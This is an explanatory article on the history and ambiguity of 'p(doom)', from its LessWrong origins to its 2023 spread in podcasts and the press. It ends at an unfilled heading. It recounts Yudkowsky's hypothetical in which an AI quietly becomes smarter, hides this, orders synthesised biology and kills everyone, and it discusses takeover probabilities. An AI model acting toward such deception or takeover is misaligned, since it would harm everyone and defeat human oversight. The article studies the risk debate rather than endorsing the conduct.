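# "What is your p(doom)?": how a question about AI catastrophe became routine in 2023, and what it did to the answers

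## What does p(doom) mean, and who used it before 2023?

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, usually given as a percentage. The notation comes from mathematics, where P(A) means the probability of an event A. "Doom" is slang for the catastrophe. The expression began as shorthand on internet forums where people argued about the dangers of AI. In 2023 it spread to the press and became a common interview question. People who ask for or give the number often don't specify the exact event, the period or the conditions.

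An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, a definition that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risk*, a website of common questions on the subject, gives a close variant that covers the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" and the lasting destruction of its potential. On this definition, a world where people live on under the permanent control of machines could count, even if nobody died in the takeover, but a war that killed a billion people and left the rest able to rebuild would not. The everyday word "doom" is looser, and *Disambiguating Doom*, a LessWrong post on the word's meanings, lists the deaths of billions alongside extinction.

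### Probability as a betting price

The "p" stands for a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes something will happen. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if the home team wins on Saturday and nothing otherwise. A fan who would pay at most £30 for the ticket is treating the probability of a win as 0.3. The teams will play this match only once, so the 0.3 reflects the fan's judgement of form, injuries and the opposition rather than how often the match ends in a home win.

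P(doom) works the same way. *What is "p(doom)"?* explains that someone who gives 20% does not mean that doom has followed in 20% of some set of comparable cases. The figure is the probability that catastrophe happens, not the probability that it is inevitable, despite what the word "doom" suggests. A person can say 20% and still believe that good decisions would lower it.

Unlike the fan's price on the match, a p(doom) can't be tested by a payout. The fan finds out how good the price was on Saturday evening, when the £100 is either paid out or not. Nobody can collect on human extinction, so a person who names a p(doom) has no money at stake and will never get a result that proves the number right.

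A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another happens. Write D for an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and A for people building AI far more capable than themselves. P(D | A) is then the probability of D assuming A, and the two are related by

P(D) = P(D | A) × P(A) + P(D | not A) × P(not A).

A person might give A a probability of 0.5 and catastrophe a probability of 0.2 if A happens, with negligible risk otherwise. Their P(D) is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If asked for their p(doom), they could honestly answer 20% or 10%, depending on whether they took the question to be conditional on A.

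A person's answer depends partly on the elicitation, which is the process of getting them to state a probability, including the wording, answer format and setting. A written question that spells out A is one elicitation, and a host asking "what's your p(doom)?" at the end of a podcast is another.

### Tyler in 2009, Shah in 2021

The earliest known use of p(doom) is in a sceptical comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left on 25 May 2009 on LessWrong, a forum the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded that February. Under a post called "This Failing Earth", Tyler wondered why p(doom) had been "so consistently overestimated" and suggested attention-seeking as one reason. He noted that people paid attention when Martin Rees mentioned a probability of 0.5 in his book *Our Final Century*. He also made fun of the Doomsday Clock, which scientists had kept a few minutes from midnight for half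 a century. Tyler was using "doom" to mean the end of the world from any cause, not specifically AI.

In 2010 Tyler used the expression to criticise the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which raised money for work on the dangers of AI. He wrote that anyone interested in "p(DOOM)" would be unwise to consult "a DOOM-mongering organisation" that wanted their dollars. Readers voted the comment down to a score of minus four.

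Commenters disputed the institute's motives in several threads. One pointed out that the fear would be a poor trick for making money, since the institute raised very little and its message invited public ridicule. Another accepted that such organisations are a biased source, because the people who join them already think the risk is high, but doubted that anyone could get "a good, stable probability estimate" for a question of this size.

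The two comments are on record, but Tyler's claim to have coined the term is harder to establish. Later accounts credit him as the presumed first user, and someone may have used it earlier on a mailing list or in conversation. More than one person could also easily have invented it independently, since anyone used to writing P(rain) can write P(doom).

The next documented use comes eleven years later, from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote summaries for the *Alignment Newsletter*. In late 2021, MIRI arranged a series of long written discussions between Yudkowsky and researchers who were less pessimistic than he was. MIRI dates Shah's part to 6–14 November, and the log was posted on LessWrong on 28 February 2022, according to the closing thread of the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022).

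That log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), works through an imagined disaster. A laboratory trains one system on video games, text, images and puzzles, and the system starts trying to manipulate people while the staff are still debating whether to let it trade stocks. Shah replied that he could see how this led to existential catastrophe if the programmers ignored such an early warning sign. He added in brackets that this was "potentially cruxy for p(doom)". On the forum, a crux is a point that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. So Shah was saying that his probability of catastrophe might depend on how the programmers would react, though he gave no figure. Yudkowsky answered that the programmers would, he thought, see the warning but have no real fix. He did not ask what "p(doom)" meant.

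Shah did not explain the term, which suggests that he expected to be understood, perhaps because people were already using it in private. This is weak evidence of earlier use, since anyone familiar with probability could probably work out what the notation meant. A LessWrong reader later searched for uses between Tyler's 2010 comment and Shah's remark, found none, and guessed that the two were independent. It is unknown whether the 2021 use came from the 2010 one or, if it did, how.

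### Asking for the number before it had a name

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu, began sending researchers questions about AI. The *‘x-risk’ directory* on gwern.net dates the interviews to 2011–2013. LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI* lists 36 participants, including the AI researchers Nils Nilsson and Jürgen Schmidhuber and the mathematician Timothy Gowers. In his standard email, which he reproduces in *XiXiDu’s AI Risk Interview Series*, Kruel said that he was not a journalist and wanted to gauge "the academic awareness and perception of risks from AI", and he named the people he had already interviewed.

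Most of Kruel's questions were about timing and speed. He asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI about as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. He also asked how likely such a system was to improve itself to vastly superhuman ability within hours, days or less than five years. He wrote the last question as a conditional probability, asking for the chance of "human extinction by AI" within 100 years, given that someone creates AI "capable of self-modification and not provably non-dangerous".

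Kruel asked far more carefully than later interviewers did. He specified the event, the period and the condition, and he asked in writing, which gave people time to think. His series still had critics. The LessWrong page's edit history shows that the series was for a time labelled "poorly thought-out" there, and that editors argued over whether he had worded his questions in a way that invited contempt for the subject.

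Shane Legg answered a differently worded set of questions in 2011. He had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. According to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, he gave the interview a year after co-founding the AI company DeepMind. Kruel asked him what probability he assigned to "negative/extremely negative consequences as a result of badly done AI". A note defined "negative" as human extinction and "extremely negative" as human suffering.

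Legg first responded that it depended a lot on the definitions. He thought that humans would probably die out eventually and that technology would likely play a part. But he saw extinction within a year of something like human-level AI as very different from extinction within a million years. For extinction within a year, he wrote, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He did not think anybody had a good estimate. He considered prolonged suffering quite unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do so efficiently. Elsewhere in the interview he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second.

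Legg answered the question about timing without qualification, giving 2018, 2028 and 2050 as the years by which he saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI. He had his own forecast for this and revisited it regularly. On 31 December 2011 he announced that he was again leaving it unchanged, as a log-normal distribution (a lopsided curve with a long tail towards later dates) with its peak at 2025 and its mean at 2028. He offered no comparable forecast for extinction. He narrowed the question, gave a range whose top was ten times its bottom, and said that he did not know.

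Outside the forum, people could discuss the same fear without giving a number. In August 2011 the investor Jaan Tallinn told a conference in Copenhagen that AI superior to humans might wipe them out. Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011) reports that he had no doubt such AI was coming soon and wanted more people to think about the risk. The blogger, who admitted knowing little about the topic, reported his worry but gave no probability.

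### Why people already traded probabilities

Kruel's questions suited LessWrong, the site he was writing for. It was the main meeting point of the rationalist community, people who try to reason better by correcting for known cognitive biases. Yudkowsky's founding essays there taught Bayesian inference, in which a person starts with a probability for a claim and raises or lowers it according to how much better or worse new evidence fits that claim than its rivals. Someone who reasons this way needs a starting number rather than a general statement of worry.

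Members also saw numbers and bets as a check on themselves. In a public discussion quoted in Shah and Yudkowsky's log, the AI researcher Richard Ngo explained why he kept asking Yudkowsky for advance predictions. He compared it to asking people to make bets, which helps to "distinguish post-hoc confabulations from actual predictions". People can make up an explanation for any outcome once they know it, so a bet made beforehand is a better test of their views.

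Giving a number also helped because words like "optimist" meant different things to different groups. In one LessWrong exchange, a researcher who put the risk at about 5% said that people cited him as an optimist. He thought this was because they were comparing him with MIRI, where he would not have been surprised by a median estimate of around 50%. At the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group in Oxford, the same 5% would have put him on the pessimistic side. The other person in the exchange acknowledged that they were all just playing with "incredibly uncertain numbers about fuzzy scenarios".

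Effective altruists, who try to work out how money and careers can do the most good, also wanted the figures so that they could compare causes. If the future could hold, say, 10²⁰ lives, then lowering the probability of extinction by 10⁻¹⁸ saves 100 lives in expectation. This arithmetic gives great weight to tiny probabilities that nobody can check. One LessWrong commenter asked another whether he could reduce the risk by 10⁻¹⁸ if he put all his resources into it, since even so little "could be enough". The other agreed that individuals could do more than that, but he believed that the Singularity Institute was raising the risk through unintended consequences, which makes the same calculation an argument against giving it any money.

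A rough figure was enough for choosing a career. On the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical work, one participant in a discussion of Shah's views wrote that a 10% chance of catastrophe is "plenty high enough" to bring people into the field. The same participant knew of few public statements in which safety researchers gave their probabilities, and another relied on impressions from conversation, so researchers seem to have shared many of their estimates in private.

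Stating a probability could also start an argument about the reasons for it. *Other Existential Risks*, an early LessWrong post, argues that there was no reason to assign a high probability to runaway superhuman intelligence on the short timescale that Yudkowsky expected, and complains that nobody at the institute had explained that expectation in detail. It also mentions a worked estimate of the timescale that Tyler, despite his mockery, had put on his own web page.

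At the end of 2022, p(doom) was still insider shorthand among rationalists and some AI researchers. They could use it without saying what counted as doom or what conditions the estimate depended on, because they assumed their listeners had read the same essays. ChatGPT had come out that November, and within months people who hadn't read those essays were hearing the question "What is your p(doom)?"

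## How did it become a standard interview question in 2023?

The question reached a wider public through podcasts in the spring of 2023, although the hosts of one early and alarming interview never asked it. Bankless' *We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), a 98-minute episode of a cryptocurrency podcast, came out on 20 February. The hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, had planned to begin with ChatGPT and finish with crypto. After Yudkowsky explained why he expected AI to kill everyone, Adams said that the crypto questions felt pointless, and the hosts dropped them. In an introduction recorded afterwards, Adams warned people not to listen unless they were ready for "an existential crisis".

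The catastrophe Yudkowsky described starts in a research laboratory, where an AI system crosses some threshold, such as becoming able to write the next AI. It gets much smarter without telling anyone. It emails instructions to companies that make DNA and proteins to order, and pays an unwitting person to mix the deliveries. The mixture produces microscopic machines that copy themselves using sunlight and air, and a couple of days later everybody on Earth dies in the same second. Yudkowsky offered this as a plan that a system about as smart as himself could devise, and thought a smarter one might find something better. In his account, the AI could kill everyone without hating them, as long as it wanted something else and had a use for their atoms.

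The hosts asked Yudkowsky in several ways how bad the outlook was. Adams asked whether a good outcome was possible, and Yudkowsky said that it would look like him being wrong. Hoffman asked whether all hope was lost, and Yudkowsky replied that he would not go on fighting if he had "literally zero hope". His answers suggested that he put the chance of survival very low but above zero, and neither host asked him for a more precise estimate.

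Hoffman and Adams did press Yudkowsky for a date. Hoffman asked how close people were to an AI that could build ever smarter successors, and Yudkowsky answered, "How the heck would I know?" Near the end Adams tried again, comparing himself to a patient with a terminal diagnosis who wants to know how long is left, and asked whether it was years or decades. Yudkowsky began with almost the same refusal. He recalled that two years before Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor, Fermi had thought chain reactions were 50 years away, if they were possible at all. Still, Yudkowsky said it could be three years, or 15, and he did not really see it taking 50 unless some other disaster set civilisation back.

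At another point Yudkowsky volunteered what he called a "formal phrasing" of his view, that superintelligence would kill everyone before lesser AI systems had killed a million people. Adams thought this fairly precise. It did define the event precisely, but it gave no probability, whereas a typical p(doom) is a probability for a loosely defined event.

A probability of doom did come up in a follow-up session, where the hosts passed on questions from listeners. Adams raised the common complaint that every generation believes it is the last, and that people had once said the same of nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky answered with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace for estimating a chance from very few cases. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule puts the probability of it happening on the next trial at

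(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Nuclear weapons are one trial in which the world did not end, so *s* = 0 and *n* = 1, and the chance that AI ends it is 1/3. With ten failed prophecies instead of one, it would be 1/12. Yudkowsky was describing the best estimate available to someone who knew nothing about the two technologies except that other people feared them. He did not believe either kind of answer himself, and he thought the only way to improve on the estimate was to learn how the technologies work.

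### From Yudkowsky to Christiano

Adams extended his medical comparison by asking which other doctors he and Hoffman should consult. Yudkowsky named Paul Christiano as the person with "a coherent technical view" who disagreed with him. Christiano had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). Yudkowsky also suggested the economist Robin Hanson, an old opponent from the LessWrong days. Both men had appeared on the show by the end of April.

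*Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, listed eight estimates of the risk, from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to more than 90% for Yudkowsky. The blogger complained that online arguments about AI usually pit someone who thinks the risk is zero against someone who thinks it is any higher. Among people who were already worried, he wrote, the numbers varied "all over the place". SSC Podcast (2023) released a reading of the post on 25 March, so the list was in circulation about a month before the Christiano interview.

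The list was rough. Two of the eight entries were for groups, and one, the 50% beside Holden Karnofsky's name, came from what the blogger called "a somewhat related question". He also warned that the list misleadingly made everyone but Yudkowsky look like a moderate, because he had trouble thinking of other well-known pessimists who had publicly given a specific figure. The list therefore left out anyone who had grave fears but had given no number. He put his own estimate last, at about 33% "if you force me", and admitted that he went back and forth more than he could justify. After eight other figures, readers would probably have noticed if he had left out his own.

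Interviewers in April were still mostly asking for arguments. For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Dwarkesh Patel spent four hours suggesting reasons why AI might not kill everyone while Yudkowsky argued against them. Patel told impatient listeners to skip to the crux, a 69-minute debate about his main reasons for thinking doom unlikely. In his summary of the interview he called doom "unlikely" but gave no percentage. On 17 April the Bankless hosts released Bankless' *Eliezer is Wrong. We’re NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson* (2023), a conversation of an hour and 42 minutes that they advertised as a sequel to the February episode. Comparing Hanson's arguments with Yudkowsky's therefore meant listening for well over three hours.

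When Christiano came on in the last week or so of April, the hosts asked him the chance of a "full-out Eliezer Yudkowsky doom scenario", according to Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in 'doom'* (2023). They were now asking for a p(doom) without using the term, and they defined doom by referring to an earlier guest, which regular listeners would have understood. The definition was awkward for Christiano because he disagreed with Yudkowsky about how the catastrophe would unfold. Yudkowsky expected an extremely fast transformation, whereas Christiano imagined something like a year between AI systems that are "a pretty big deal" and much faster change. He gave two figures for different events, "maybe" 10–20% and "maybe" 50/50.

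Christiano had already had a more careful version of this conversation in December 2021 on AXRP (2021), a podcast about research on existential risk from AI. He spoke of a 10% or 20% "hit to human potential in expectation", meaning the average loss over all the ways the future might go. The host, Daniel Filan, asked whether that figure assumed that people had failed to align AI or already allowed for the chance that they would succeed. Christiano said it was unconditional, and that if he knew alignment had failed as badly as possible, he would expect a loss close to 100%. Filan was checking whether the figure was something like P(D) or something like P(D | A). His question was short, but he had to know the subject well enough to see that the figure could mean either.

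### Three headlines in a day

The Christiano interview became news on 3 May. Business Insider put the 50% figure in its headline, as did The Independent in *ChatGPT creator says there’s 50% chance AI ends in ‘doom’*. Fortune led with the lower range in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (Bove, 2023). Christiano had left OpenAI in 2021, before the company released ChatGPT.

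None of this was new to people who followed the field. Christiano had mentioned 10–20% for a related quantity on AXRP sixteen months earlier, and the same range appeared beside his name in the March list. But now reporters wanted it. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, and more than a thousand technologists had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on anything more powerful. In the same week as the three headlines, Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, told the New York Times that he did not think companies should scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it. Hinton was far better known than Christiano, but his warning did not include a percentage, as Christiano's did.

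Bove's article also cites a Stanford University survey, published that April, in which 36% of researchers said that handing important decisions to AI could lead to a "nuclear-level catastrophe". That figure is the share of respondents who thought such a catastrophe possible, and could include researchers who put the chance at one in a million. Christiano's 10–20% was his own estimate of the probability of a takeover. The figures appear within a few paragraphs of each other, so readers could easily have taken them for rival estimates of the same danger.

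Near the end of the story, Bove also reported the views of two dissenters. The entrepreneur Perry Metzger thought that any AI capable of revolt was probably years or decades off and that its makers would have time to steer it. Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Meta, called the idea of AI developing uncontrollable abilities overnight "utterly impossible". Neither gave a figure. The order of paragraphs in a single story about Christiano is weak evidence of how dissenters were treated, but "10 to 20%" is easier to fit in a headline than Metzger's view.

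### The phrase goes public

By mid-July the general press was using the term itself. In a headline, the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, wrote that it had begun as "a dark in-joke" and might be one of the most important questions facing humanity. The reporter wrote that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had "shared his p(doom)", as though it were normal for a professor to have one.

Fast Company, an American business magazine, published an explainer on how readers could calculate their own p(doom). One reference dates it 12 July 2023 and another 7 December. The simplest explanation is that somebody misread a date written in figures, since Americans put the month first and most other people put the day first. December seems more likely, because several outlets explained the term that week. If July is correct, instructions for calculating a p(doom) were in print five months earlier.

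Kevin Roose wrote about the term in the New York Times on 6 December. The next day, Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) cited the Times and told readers that a new word was "apparently sweeping the tech world". As "apparently" suggests, the reporter was passing on what another newspaper had noticed, so the two articles are not independent evidence that the question was widespread. In May, Business Insider had needed an interview with a named expert to make a story out of a probability, but by December the question alone was enough for a story.

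The same article also shows how little it took to answer the question. The reporter introduced p(doom) as "a score out of 100", with 80 as the mark of a "doomer" and 5 as an example of a low score, then gave their own as "maybe 0.05". Out of 100, that is one chance in 2,000, but on the usual scale from 0 to 1 it is 5%, which is 100 times higher. The reporter gave the number as part of a joke, in which the reason for optimism was that humanity had invented White Claw, an alcoholic fizzy drink, and then a version without the alcohol.

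Politicians were discussing the same fear by then. According to *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), Senator Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, thought ordinary committee hearings inadequate for AI and set up a series of forums with outside experts, starting in September. The eighth, on long-term risk and the prevention of "doomsday scenarios", took place on 6 December, the day of Roose's article. In his prepared remarks, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (Schumer, 2023), he asked for a discussion in "concrete and sober terms" and wanted to know what guardrails, if any, the country should adopt. He did not ask for probabilities in these remarks, though they cover only the first few minutes of a two-hour meeting. Afterwards he told reporters that the panellists had been calmer than the public warnings about AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial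 intelligence*.

### An icebreaker in San Francisco

P(doom) also became small talk outside interviews. In *The doom scale*, an undated opinion column for the Israeli business paper Calcalist, Levin describes a party at a San Francisco mansion shared by ten tech workers, most of them in AI. Soon after she joined a group in the living room, she heard "So what's your p-doom?" She had spent almost a year working at a Silicon Valley AI start-up and had often heard people use the question to start casual conversations at social gatherings. This is one person's account of one social circle, and because the column is undated, it can't show that people were doing this in 2023.

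As an icebreaker, the question resembles asking people what they do for a living. Someone who answers 80 or 5 percent tells listeners roughly where they stand before giving any arguments. Business Insider described p(doom) as a term "to signal your opinion", and explained that a high number makes you a doomer, someone who thinks AI is developing too fast and too recklessly.

Understanding the question also marks a person as an insider, since a guest who has to ask what p(doom) means is clearly new. The Business Insider reporter joked that the people overheard saying "p(doom)" might have been looking for the "pee room". Guests at these parties may well have cared about the answer too, but a question that identifies insiders will get asked even when nobody in the room expects to learn much about the probability of extinction.

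Some hosts later began to answer the question themselves. When Lex Fridman interviewed Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, in June 2025, he said his own p(doom) was about 10%, and the published transcript has a separate chapter on the subject. By then the phrase had spread beyond the technology industry. In 2024 the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its new record label p(doom) Records.

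### Why interviewers liked it

Kruel told the researchers he wrote to in 2011 why he wanted their probabilities, and Ngo explained why he kept asking Yudkowsky for predictions. The podcast hosts of 2023 were less explicit. Adams said he wanted second opinions, as a patient would, and that he was asking simple questions because he thought many listeners had them too. Patel said he had been looking for reasons to doubt Yudkowsky. These reasons explain why they had the conversations but not why a host would want a percentage, which has to be inferred from how the format works.

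Hosts may have adopted the question partly because it requires no preparation. In his introduction to the February episode, Adams said the interview had left him wanting to refute some of Yudkowsky's claims, but admitted that he did not know enough "to fully disagree with anything he's saying". A host in that position can't easily cross-examine a specialist about how training shapes an AI system's goals, but he can ask how likely the disaster is and put the same question to the next specialist. If one says 90% and the other 10%, he has found a large disagreement without having to follow either argument. Viewers of a cryptocurrency show are also used to prices, which summarize a great deal of argument in one number. Yudkowsky had used market prices to explain superintelligence to them, and Adams had assured him that "we're all crypto investors here".

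The question also takes little time to include. Patel's shortcut to the central disagreement took 69 minutes, whereas a guest can say "10 to 20%" in a couple of seconds, at any point in the conversation and on any show. An editor can then quote the answer. Because the answers are all probabilities, anyone can list them side by side, as the Astral Codex Ten blogger did in March, even when the speakers were answering somewhat different questions.

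Guests may have given a number because it sounds candid, and because refusing can look evasive when other people in the field have already given theirs. This is a guess about their motives, but it fits the blogger's "if you force me" and Yudkowsky's behaviour when Adams asked him a second time to name a date.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the interviews in which hosts asked for a p(doom) in 2023, or a study of how often people searched for the term. The case for calling it a standard question rests on the episodes and on reporters who said they kept hearing it. This is decent evidence that the question spread, but it gives little indication of how widely. Some of the increase must also have come from the growing number of interviews about AI. After ChatGPT, far more hosts were talking to AI researchers, so more of them would have asked the question even if the share of hosts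 who asked it had not risen.

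## Were the people who answered talking about the same event?

"What's your p(doom)?" leaves four things open: which outcomes count as doom, how soon it has to happen, whether to assume that people build very advanced AI, and whether the probability already allows for success at aligning it. In 2021, Filan asked Christiano about the last point to clarify his figure. People who interpret these points differently give probabilities for different events, and their answers don't show the difference.

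Isaac King, who had argued about the subject at length on Twitter, complained about this in January 2024 in a LessWrong post called *Stop talking about p(doom)*. He listed four probabilities that people might mean:

- that AI kills everyone within 5–10 years
- that AI kills everyone within 80–200 years
- that everyone dies shortly after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people at most things), assuming it arrives
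- that everyone dies shortly after the arrival of superintelligence, assuming it arrives

He thought there were about ten more. In a footnote he added that Lex Fridman apparently meant the chance of AI killing everyone at any point in the future, and that many people also counted nuclear war and climate change.

### Does everyone have to die?

All four of King's versions end in death. Another LessWrong writer objected to the term because it also covers futures in which nobody dies early. Some utilitarians would say humanity had lost nearly everything if it stayed on one planet when it could have filled a galaxy with happy lives, even if everyone born lived very well. One person might therefore be picturing machines that take people apart for their atoms, while another with the same p(doom) pictures a slow loss of influence that leaves everyone comfortable. The writer pointed out that preventing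 these two outcomes would probably take different measures.

It is also unclear whether "doom" includes the death of almost everyone. One critic of the term had met people who thought that AI might kill 99.999% of humanity but would keep a few thousand people alive for science or for trade with aliens. They put their p(doom) at about zero because they took "doom" to mean extinction.

A very long dictatorship is also hard to classify. A commenter on *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagined an immortal tyrant who uses AI to hold power for a thousand years, after which people get another chance at a good future. This isn't an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, because the loss isn't permanent, though anyone living under the tyrant would probably call it doom.

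A commenter under King's post invented a conversation between Alice and Bob, who both think that AI will very probably take power away from humanity but probably won't kill everyone. Alice says her p(doom) is 90% because she counts the loss of power as doom, while Bob, who counts only extinction, says 5% and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob sees a 5% chance of humanity losing power, when he puts it at 95% and accepts it as a consequence of building AI. They disagree about whether losing power is acceptable, but after hearing each other's numbers they are likely to argue about the odds.

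### Deadlines, conditions and precautions

The deadline can affect an estimate as much as the choice of outcome does. In August 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, appeared on the podcast Doom Debates. By one listener's account, he gave about 12% for doom and at least 9% for extinction by 2050. The listener, whose own figures were 60% and 10%, thought Buterin was far too confident that doom would come soon if it came at all. The listener's p(doom) was five times Buterin's, but their estimates for extinction by 2050 were almost the same.

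People argue about different things depending on whether the question assumes advanced AI. Two people who disagree about extinction within ten years may really disagree about whether language models can lead to AGI. If both assume that superintelligence exists, that dispute no longer matters, and they argue instead about how hard it is to align. One participant in the X-Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters debated a well-defined version of the question, found the arguments frustrating but learned from them that the main disagreement was over whether AI would transform the world this century.

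People also make different assumptions about precautions. Some give a low number because they think racing ahead would be so dangerous that humanity is bound to notice and slow down. Others who are just as afraid of a race give a high number, either because they don't expect anyone to slow down or because they take the question to be about what happens if nobody does.

### One set of beliefs, four answers

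Suppose a woman gives 80% to people building superhuman AI this century and 40% to their doing so within ten years. If they build it, she gives 30% to humanity permanently losing control. If humanity loses control, she gives 50% to extinction. Assume for simplicity that any harm follows at once, and that AI poses no such danger unless it becomes superhuman. Her beliefs then give these probabilities:

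- extinction within ten years: 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6%
- extinction this century: 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.12, or 12%
- loss of control this century: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, or 24%
- loss of control, assuming that people build superhuman AI: 30%

She could honestly give any of the four as her p(doom), and the highest is five times the lowest. A journalist who heard 6% from her in January and 30% in June might report that she had become much more frightened, when only her understanding of the question had changed.

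The same number can also stand for different events. Her probability that people lose control within ten years is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%, the same as her probability of extinction this century. Her 30% also takes into account what she expects people to do to keep control. If she thinks it would be 60% without those efforts, she will give a number twice as high to someone who asks what would happen if nobody tried.

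### What Christiano said and what the press printed

Christiano's appearance on Bankless is a real example of this. The episode notes for *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (Adams and Hoffman, 2023), dated 22 April, list a chapter called "Percentage Likelihood of Death by AI". It begins 9 minutes and 20 seconds into an episode of nearly two hours, and the conversation moves on to timing about two minutes later.

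As Bove quoted him, Christiano gave 10–20% for an AI takeover with "many, most humans dead". He also gave "a 50-50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. The second figure assumes that human-level AI exists, and it covers more kinds of disaster. Part of his reasoning, quoted in The Independent, was that if change speeds up enormously after people build AI, many later troubles "may feel like AI problems" because they follow so closely.

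On 27 April Christiano published a post that answered several versions of the question separately. He defined "powerful AI" as AI that makes human labour obsolete. He defined a takeover as an outcome in which AI systems govern the world and people have failed to make them share human values or care much about helping humans, whether or not anyone is killed.

| Event | Probability | Parts |
|---|---|---|
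| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI that humans build; 7% by smarter AI that those systems go on to build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% deaths without a takeover; 15% other ways, such as a permanent dystopia |

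The events overlap. A takeover that kills most people within ten years belongs in both of the first two rows, so adding 22% to 20% would count it twice. Christiano started with the 22% and added only the 9% for deaths without a takeover, which gives 31%, and then the 15% for other ways of ruining the future, which gives 46%.

These figures fit Christiano's interview well. The 11% for a takeover that kills most people falls within his 10–20%, and 46% is close to "50-50". The press had quoted him accurately, but readers couldn't tell which outcome the 50% referred to. The Independent wrote that he saw a significant chance of the technology leading to "the destruction of humanity", and gave only the 50% figure. Of the 46 percentage points in his breakdown, 20 were for futures in which most people die within ten years and 26 for futures in which most survive. The 11% for a deadly takeover was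 less than a quarter of the figure in the headline.

The Independent's article said that the 50% applied once AI matched human intelligence, but its headline left out that condition. Neither included the 10–20%, the bad futures that most people survive, or the deaths from causes other than a takeover, and neither mentioned how rough the numbers were. Christiano's post had been public for six days when the headlines appeared. In it, he wrote that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, and that readers should treat his figures as having "0.5 significant figures". He also wrote that only the 15% for a takeover by AI that humans build had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that.

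The Independent had attached Christiano's higher figure, 46%, to a description that suggests everyone dies. Bankless made the opposite mistake in its written summary of the interview. It reported a 10–20% chance of misaligned AI leading to "a catastrophic outcome for the human race", attaching his lower figure to a description broad enough to cover many of the futures included in his 46%.

Other outlets simplified the numbers differently. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* quoted the full range but put only the top of it in the headline. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* took the story from Business Insider and led with 50%. Someone who saw only that week's headlines could have thought Christiano's p(doom) was 10%, 20% or 50%.

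Even Christiano's careful version left readers with questions. One asked what "most humans" meant, and he said more than half. He admitted that in the 46% figure he had loosely treated most people dying as extinction. Another asked whether the 7% for later takeovers had the same ten-year limit as the other rows. He thought almost all the takeover risk fell within ten years of powerful AI, but said his views weren't precise enough to give different estimates with and without the limit.

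When readers asked about precautions, Christiano said his figures assumed people would do their best to prevent a disaster. Without any such effort, he put the chance of a takeover by AI that humans build at about 50% rather than 15%. If nobody made an effort for the indefinite future, he thought the chance of an eventual takeover might be 80–90%. But he doubted that the idea of "no effort" was fully coherent, and he found it hard to separate voluntary measures from government regulation.

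### Is "I'm worried about AI" any clearer?

Defenders of p(doom) reply that ordinary language is no clearer. One LessWrong commenter argued that "I'm worried about AI risk" is just as vague as "P(doom) = 50%", and that 50% is alarming even if two people mean slightly different things by it. *What is "p(doom)"?* gives the example of "I'm optimistic", which could mean a risk below 1% to one person and below 20% to another. A percentage clears up that confusion about likelihood, but the listener still doesn't know which event the speaker means.

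The critic who wrote the original post replied to the commenter that vague statements are fine as long as people notice that they are vague. Someone who hears "I'm worried about AI" knows that they have learned little and may ask what the worry is, whereas a number like "40%" is more likely to make them think they have understood. The Christiano headlines support the critic here, since several outlets reported his number without explaining what event it referred to.

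The problem is easier to fix in conversation, where people can define the term when they answer. Another commenter defines it as the chance that everyone dies within a generation of superintelligence, and adds that other bad outcomes are likely too. This definition fits in one sentence, but an editor can still cut it from the published answer.

Some people have written out their views at length because others misunderstood them. The Astral Codex Ten blogger wrote *My AI Opinions* after a "minor spat" with someone who had misinterpreted him. Before giving dates for AGI, he defined it as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Another writer published a breakdown after quoting figures on a podcast and seeing people misread them. The writer put roughly 31% on doom, 36% on things turning out fine and 33% on "???". Podcast listeners who heard only "31%" would have assumed a 69% chance of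 things turning out fine, nearly twice the writer's estimate.

### Comparing and averaging the answers

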